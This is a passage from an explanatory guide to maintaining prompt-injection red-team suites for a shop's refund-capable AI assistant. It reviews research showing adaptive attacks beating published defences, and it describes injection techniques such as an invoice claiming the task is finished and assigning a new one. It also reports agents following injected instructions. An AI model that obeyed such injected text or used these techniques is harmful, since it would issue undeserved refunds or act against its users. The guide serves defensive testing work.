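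- Each run stops after 20 tool calls or two minutes. A spending limit of £60 a night, set on the provider's account, stops an agent that gets stuck in a loop.
- Before each campaign, the pipeline tries to contact an outside server that Copperline owns. If the connection succeeds, the campaign doesn't start.

The last precaution is important because the isolation can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a developer might open the network to install a package and forget to close it again.

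Booth and colleagues similarly recommend separating the environments for development, training and testing, limiting how much users can consume, and keeping production data out of environments the organisation hasn't approved for it. *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) describes a commercial platform that contains agents by limiting which files, networks, tools and credentials they can use. NVIDIA itself claimed, after the attack, that the platform could have stopped it.

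The testing tool needs protection as well. AI-Infra-Guard has no login and holds the keys for every model it tests, so its developers warn against connecting it to the internet. It also reads files that an attacker may have written, which can contain instructions aimed at the scanner. The developers now separate such text from the scanner's own instructions, but told Help Net Security that this is no guarantee. A clean scan of a suspicious skill is therefore only weak evidence that the skill is safe.

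### What the standards ask for

NIST's SP 800-218A, which is voluntary, lists red teaming, penetration testing and adversarial testing among the ways to test a model. It suggests automating tests in the pipeline as regression tests where possible, and recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. Its recommendations are a starting point, not a checklist. It covers only development, so Copperline's production sampling is outside its scope. It deals only with cybersecurity and refers readers elsewhere for privacy.

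OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more specific: version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each written so that someone can check it. Level 1 is for every AI application, Level 2 for those that serve customers or process personal data, and Level 3 for critical or high-value systems. Copperline should aim for Level 2. Requirement numbers can change between versions, so a test report should include the version with each number. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 is the requirement that an agent's credentials change on a schedule.

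*C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a partly translated draft chapter, shows how such requirements fit into a pipeline, though the wording and levels may differ in version 1.0. At Level 1, the draft requires a version-controlled set of red-team prompts that runs on every model update or release. Level 2 adds an automated evaluator that flags any regression beyond a defined threshold, but the draft doesn't say how to choose the threshold. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defences in use, appear only at Level 3. Under this draft, Copperline could meet Level 2 with a fixed set of prompts. Jannawar's hardened target passed that kind of test before the genetic algorithm broke it.

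OWASP's AI Testing Guide gives testers test procedures instead of requirements. It groups the procedures by whether they concern the application, the model, the infrastructure or the data.

The EU's AI Act imposes testing duties only on certain AI systems and developers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests.

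An AI shop assistant that answers questions about kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk. Copperline doesn't develop a model with systemic risk, though the company that rents it the model may well develop one. Copperline can ask that company for its test results, but those tests won't have covered Copperline's refund tool, documents or system prompt.

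## How is a test suite kept current?

A fixed suite of attacks becomes less informative as it ages. Developers train models against published attacks, attackers invent new ones, and the application gains tools that the suite doesn't cover. Copperline's failure rate on last year's attacks could fall to zero while a customer could still use a newer attack to get an undeserved refund.

### Old attacks and new ones

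*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, compared existing attacks with new ones on one model. CAISI staff ran AgentDojo, the test bed of simulated workplaces, on agents that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than the previous one, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

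The team wrote the new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in one AgentDojo setting and measured them on the rest, so the 81% doesn't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is long out of date, but a tester who used only the old attacks would have underestimated the risk by a factor of seven.

Testing each attack only once understated the real risk. Across five injection tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked and could do serious damage, while a scheme to steal files and demand a ransom worked much less often.

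The attack goals in a suite can also be out of date. CAISI found that AgentDojo had no tests for running a downloaded program, copying all of a user's files to a stranger or sending personalised phishing emails. CAISI added tests for all three, and the agent frequently followed the malicious instructions.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most defences reported attack success rates near zero, but used fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose search algorithms with little compute. Nasr and colleagues chose and adapted an attack for each defence. Their three automated methods were following the model's gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and having a language model mutate the best prompts found so far. They also held a competition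 with over 500 participants.

| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent again on a different task and flag tool calls that appear in both runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
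| Circuit Breakers | Train the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude the oracle's mistakes. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is stronger.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This shows that the search missed attacks that people could find, but not that a typical red-teamer would beat it, because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program.

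Unlike a Copperline customer, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, could see the confidence score for each attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend this because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Effort also matters to Copperline, because its attackers mostly want free products.

### How defenders have replied

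Several works from 2026 report results for fixed and adaptive attacks side by side. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences on Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points. Both gaps are far smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, but the attackers, models and cases all differed, so this isn't evidence that defences have improved.

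*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) presents another defence and reports that it stopped 94% of injected instructions in a fixed suite and 87% from an adaptive attacker. The share of attacks that got through therefore roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. No attack authorised an action, which the system's design provably prevents.

Defences outside the model have done better than those that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test was about keeping secrets, so it provides little evidence about whether a filter would prevent an undeserved refund.

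Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. On AgentDojo, with a small Qwen model, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because an attacker who knew about Progent could have done better with the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and leave stronger, optimised attacks for later work.

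Tests of ordinary code should therefore stay useful for longer than tests of the model. Unlike a test that plants a particular sentence in a toaster review, Copperline's property-based test that no command can refund more than £50 doesn't depend on how an attacker words a message.

### Attackers that improve with each model

Automated attackers use language models to write their prompts, so they improve when those models do. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, and an injected instruction is meant to trigger an unrelated tool call, such as recording somebody's blood pressure. The unwanted call is usually harmless. A model that would otherwise obey instructions in a tool result might refuse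 a harmful one because it recognises the harm. Harmless goals, such as Copperline's requests for LANTERN-4471, avoid this confusion.

The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can try 20 injections, see the other agents' best attempts and leave notes for the other agents. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model under test resisted the first 150 attempts.

| Model under test | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
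| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |

A tester who used either Flash model as the attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. When Argon was also the attacker and used all 320 attempts, Argon resisted in only 66% of scenarios. Google ran the Gemini models without their external safeguards, so its products may resist more often. Copperline should still upgrade the model that writes its attacks at least as often as its provider upgrades the model that answers its customers.

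### Thousands of copies of one attack

Even a large collection of recent attacks can be poor. Developers often run an automated attacker against an agent, save every injection that works and retrain the agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker that finds more successful injections also leads to a more robust agent.

They used two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both trained by reinforcement learning. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and yielded 4,282. The team retrained the model on each set of attacks, then tested it on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not used in training. Two of the three repeatedly revised their injections, for around 250 attempts per task.

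The model retrained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful attack hijacked it on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model retrained on RL-Hammer's collection. The team repeated the comparison with another model and another way of retraining, and tried attacks from their own system, PIPETTE. The table gives the number of tasks out of 40 on which the most successful attack worked.

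| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. If the tasks were independent, even a gap as large as 11 against 19 would occur by chance about one time in ten between equally robust models. The results are therefore good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a more robust model, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse for training.

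He et al. think the extra attacks didn't help because both attackers found a few techniques and kept rewording them. For example, once an attacker succeeds by telling agents that the user's task is already finished, it keeps making that claim. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the attacker could satisfy such features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

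To test this explanation, the team built a measure of technique. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces the descriptions to 32 basic techniques, and a second language model scores how completely those techniques explain a new injection, from 0 to 1. On unseen attacks on Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds. The score for PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.6.

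PIPETTE uses the measure as a reward during the search:

reward for novelty = success × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

Success is scored as 0 or 1. A successful attack earns 0.05 if it is a rewording that the known techniques explain almost completely (0.95), and 0.80 if they barely explain it (0.20). A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't earn a reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones on it. Without the updates, the attacker could find one new technique and keep repeating it.

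PIPETTE's collection was also the largest on Qwen3-4B, with 8,299 attacks, and the models retrained on it were hijacked least often in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore not a problem if it covers enough techniques.

The complete system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether the planned tool call serves the user's request. During training, PIPETTE compares how likely the agent's words would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to follow it, and rewards words that are more likely under the first. This is meant to prevent agents from giving up whenever a document looks suspicious. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. On the three models tested against attackers with 250 attempts, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 10%.

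Simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so these rates don't estimate how often an attack would work on a typical task. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and the attacking model had only four billion. Gemini's results against stronger attackers suggest this matters. The team also didn't compare the language model's judgements of technique with human labels, and says poor coverage may not be the only cause of the difference between the collections.

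*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) has a practical lesson for buyers. If a vendor advertises that its agent survived thousands of attacks, Copperline should ask how many techniques those attacks used.

### Where new tests come from

Competitions produce attacks that automated tools miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one run by Gray Swan, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way around. If Copperline has room for only a few attacks from a competition, it should choose those that beat the most robust models. In LLMail-Inject, an earlier competition, players attacked a simulated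 email assistant, which is closer to Copperline's application than a coding agent is.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its competition site in October 2026. The first contest on the new site released new scenarios every week and offered $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. When the original site opened in 2024, contestants mostly attacked chatbots, and a lawyer from Melbourne became the top performer. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

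Attacks from competitions also become less effective over time. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from an earlier Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

Developers also train automated attackers. Google has built one for Gemini and OpenAI has built one for its browser agent, Atlas. Both companies use the successful attacks to harden their models. OpenAI's newer attacker, GPT-Red, trains against a defending model, and the two improve together. Such attackers can produce far more attempts than people, but developers rarely release them because criminals could use them.

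Copperline's own bug reports and incidents are fewer but more relevant, because each one involves its actual tools and customers. Staff need an easy way to report odd behaviour even when it did no harm, because a reply that ends in a strange code, for example, may be a sign that someone is practising an attack. People mostly report failures they can see, so Copperline should also search its logs for hidden ones, such as refunds that no customer requested.

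Copperline can learn about incidents at other companies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that includes case studies. Its entries describe techniques in general terms, so the tester still has to adapt them to toaster reviews or invoices. The tester can also look in ATLAS for techniques that could reach Copperline's assistant but aren't covered by any test, and write tests for those next.

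### When the categories change

Many teams label their tests with OWASP's ten categories of risk, and those change as well. OWASP published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) says that, for the first time, it checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents.

Excessive agency, which means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, moved from sixth place to third. Supply-chain risk was third in the 2025 list. A test labelled only "LLM03" under that list covers a compromised model or library, but a reader using the new list would think it tests an agent's permissions. A chart that combined results from both years would mix the two.

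The 2026 list also widened one category, replacing the 2025 list's "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media, the new category includes tool descriptions and policy information as well as the system prompt. Copperline needs new tests for these additions, such as tests that try to extract the refund tool's description. If it only renames the old category, a report that shows full coverage of the new one would be wrong.

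Copperline should give each test a permanent identifier and store the OWASP category and edition in a separate field. When the next edition appears, the tester adds a new label and keeps the old one, so results from earlier years remain readable.

### The maintenance cycle

A record of successful attack techniques is most useful when testers keep adding to it. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker a database of previously successful techniques. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of attacks from Gemini 4 Argon when the database was empty, and 34% when it contained techniques collected earlier against an older Gemini model. When the database started empty but gained each new successful technique during the test, resistance fell to 5%. With a weaker attacker, the old techniques cut resistance from 91% to 73%, and new ones cut it to 61%.

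Suppose a member of Copperline's support staff finds a draft email that no customer asked for. The log shows that the assistant saved it after reading a repairer's invoice, which claimed that the customer's question was already answered and gave the assistant a new task. Copperline turns the report into a test in eight steps:

1. Collect the evidence. The tester saves the invoice, the customer's request, the trace, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Rosa Lindqvist's invented details replace the real customer's.
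2. Reproduce the failure. The tester replays the case 20 times on the test copy of the shop, and it works seven times. The tester then changes the payload so that it asks for a draft containing LANTERN-4471, and replays it again in case the harmless version works less often.
3. Label the technique. Here the label is "claims the task is finished". The place where the text entered and the action it asked for go in separate fields.
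4. Remove duplicates. The suite already uses this technique in reviews but not in uploaded files, so the tester keeps the case. If the suite had 30 rewordings of it in invoices, the tester would keep two or three and archive the rest.
5. Generate variants. A fuzzer rewrites the payload, translates it and moves it around the invoice. The tester discards variants that no longer ask for the draft, and adds a harmless lookalike, such as an invoice marked "repair finished", to check for over-refusal.
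6. Hold some tests back. The developers who work on the assistant don't see these.
7. Record the version of the case and of its oracle together.
8. Retire the case when it can no longer reveal a fault.

Software that compares wording is poor at finding duplicates in step 4. Two invoices can use the same technique without sharing a sentence, and two nearly identical invoices can differ in the one line that matters. A language model can suggest technique labels, as in PIPETTE, but a person should check a sample. The team will throw away distinct attacks if the labels are too broad, and will count every rewording as a new technique if they are too narrow.

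**Which tests to hold back.** Copperline should hold back whole techniques instead of a random selection of variants. If it had 40 variants of the invoice and held back ten at random, a developer could fix the assistant against the 30 visible ones and then pass the hidden ten because they use the same technique. That would show that the fix works for this technique, but not that the assistant resists new techniques. Once a developer has studied a held-back failure to fix it, the tester should move the case to the visible suite and find a replacement. The same applies if Copperline uses a held-back test to train its email model.

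The oracle, the check that decides whether a test failed, needs a version number. If the tester improves it so that it also finds drafts that the assistant saved and then deleted, the failure rate may jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. Running the old and new checks on the same stored traces shows how much of the jump comes from the check. Changes to public suites cause the same problem. CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those from the original version.

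Copperline should retire a test when the tool or document type it attacks no longer exists, when another test duplicates it, or when its expected result is wrong. The tester archives each retired test with the reason, in case Copperline reintroduces the tool. A long run of passes isn't a sufficient reason to retire a test, because a change of model can bring back an old failure. To keep costs down, Copperline could run one case per technique every night and the full collection before each release.

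### Two suites, two reports

The regression suite and the search for new failures need separate reports. In the regression suite, the cases, the number of attempts and the oracle stay the same between versions, so a higher failure rate usually means the assistant has got worse. The attacks in the search keep changing, so if it succeeded on 5% of attack goals last quarter and 15% this quarter, the assistant may be weaker or the attacker better.

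Copperline can find out by saving last quarter's attacker and running every combination. Suppose it gets these success rates:

| | Last quarter's assistant | This quarter's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last quarter's attacker | 5% | 4% |
| This quarter's attacker | 18% | 15% |

The new assistant is slightly more resistant to both attackers, so returning to the old version would make things worse. The rise from 5% to 15% comes from the better attacker, not the new release. But 15% is the better estimate of the risk customers and the shop now face. The two versions can be compared only while the provider still offers the old model.

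A successful attack from the search enters the maintenance cycle like any bug report. It shouldn't count in the regression suite until the tester has reproduced and labelled it. Otherwise, finding many attacks in one week would look like a sudden decline in the system's quality.

### When to stop searching

A search could go on indefinitely, so Copperline needs some way to judge whether another night of it would be worth the money. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, which for attack techniques is:

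chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ techniques seen exactly once / successes so far

Suppose a search has produced 2,000 successful attacks, and the tester labels them and finds six techniques that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is 6 / 2,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, most further successes will be repeats. If many techniques had appeared only once, the search would probably still be finding new ones at a good rate.

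If one attempt in ten succeeds, the estimate implies that about 0.03% of attempts, or one in 3,300, will reveal a new technique. At 1p per attempt, Copperline would pay around £33 for the next new technique, and more for each one after that. It might consider this cheap because the assistant can issue refunds. The figure is rough because the estimate rests on only six techniques, and the true chance could easily be half or double the estimate.

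In ordinary fuzzing, the same calculation uses paths through the program's code instead of techniques. In an example from *STADS*, the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million after twelve hours and less than one in a million after a day. It was never zero, so a longer campaign might still have found a crash.

The estimate covers only attacks from the same generator against the same application. It assumes the 2,000 successes are random draws from one fixed source and predicts the next draw. A competitor at Gray Swan, or next year's model, is a different source and may use techniques that Copperline's fuzzer would never produce. Adding a defence also changes which attacks succeed, so the count has to start again.

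Even with one generator, the calculation fails if the search adapts. An attacker that repeats whatever worked last will produce thousands of similar successes and very few techniques that appear only once. The estimate will then approach zero because the attacker has stopped exploring, even if many other techniques would work. PISmith's 7,132 attacks might well have given such a result. A search that rewards novelty, like PIPETTE's, has the opposite problem, because each update makes the attacker more likely to try something that couldn't have been predicted from its earlier attacks.

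Copperline can avoid part of this problem by freezing the attacker when the search ends, so that it stops learning and its pool of seeds stays fixed, and then drawing a new random sample of attacks from it. The estimate is then valid for that frozen attacker, but the tester needs attacks from another source to find out what the attacker is missing. If a recent competition used 20 techniques that could apply to Copperline's assistant and the search has found only 12 of them, the tester should change the attacker rather than run it longer, even if the estimate is 0.3%.
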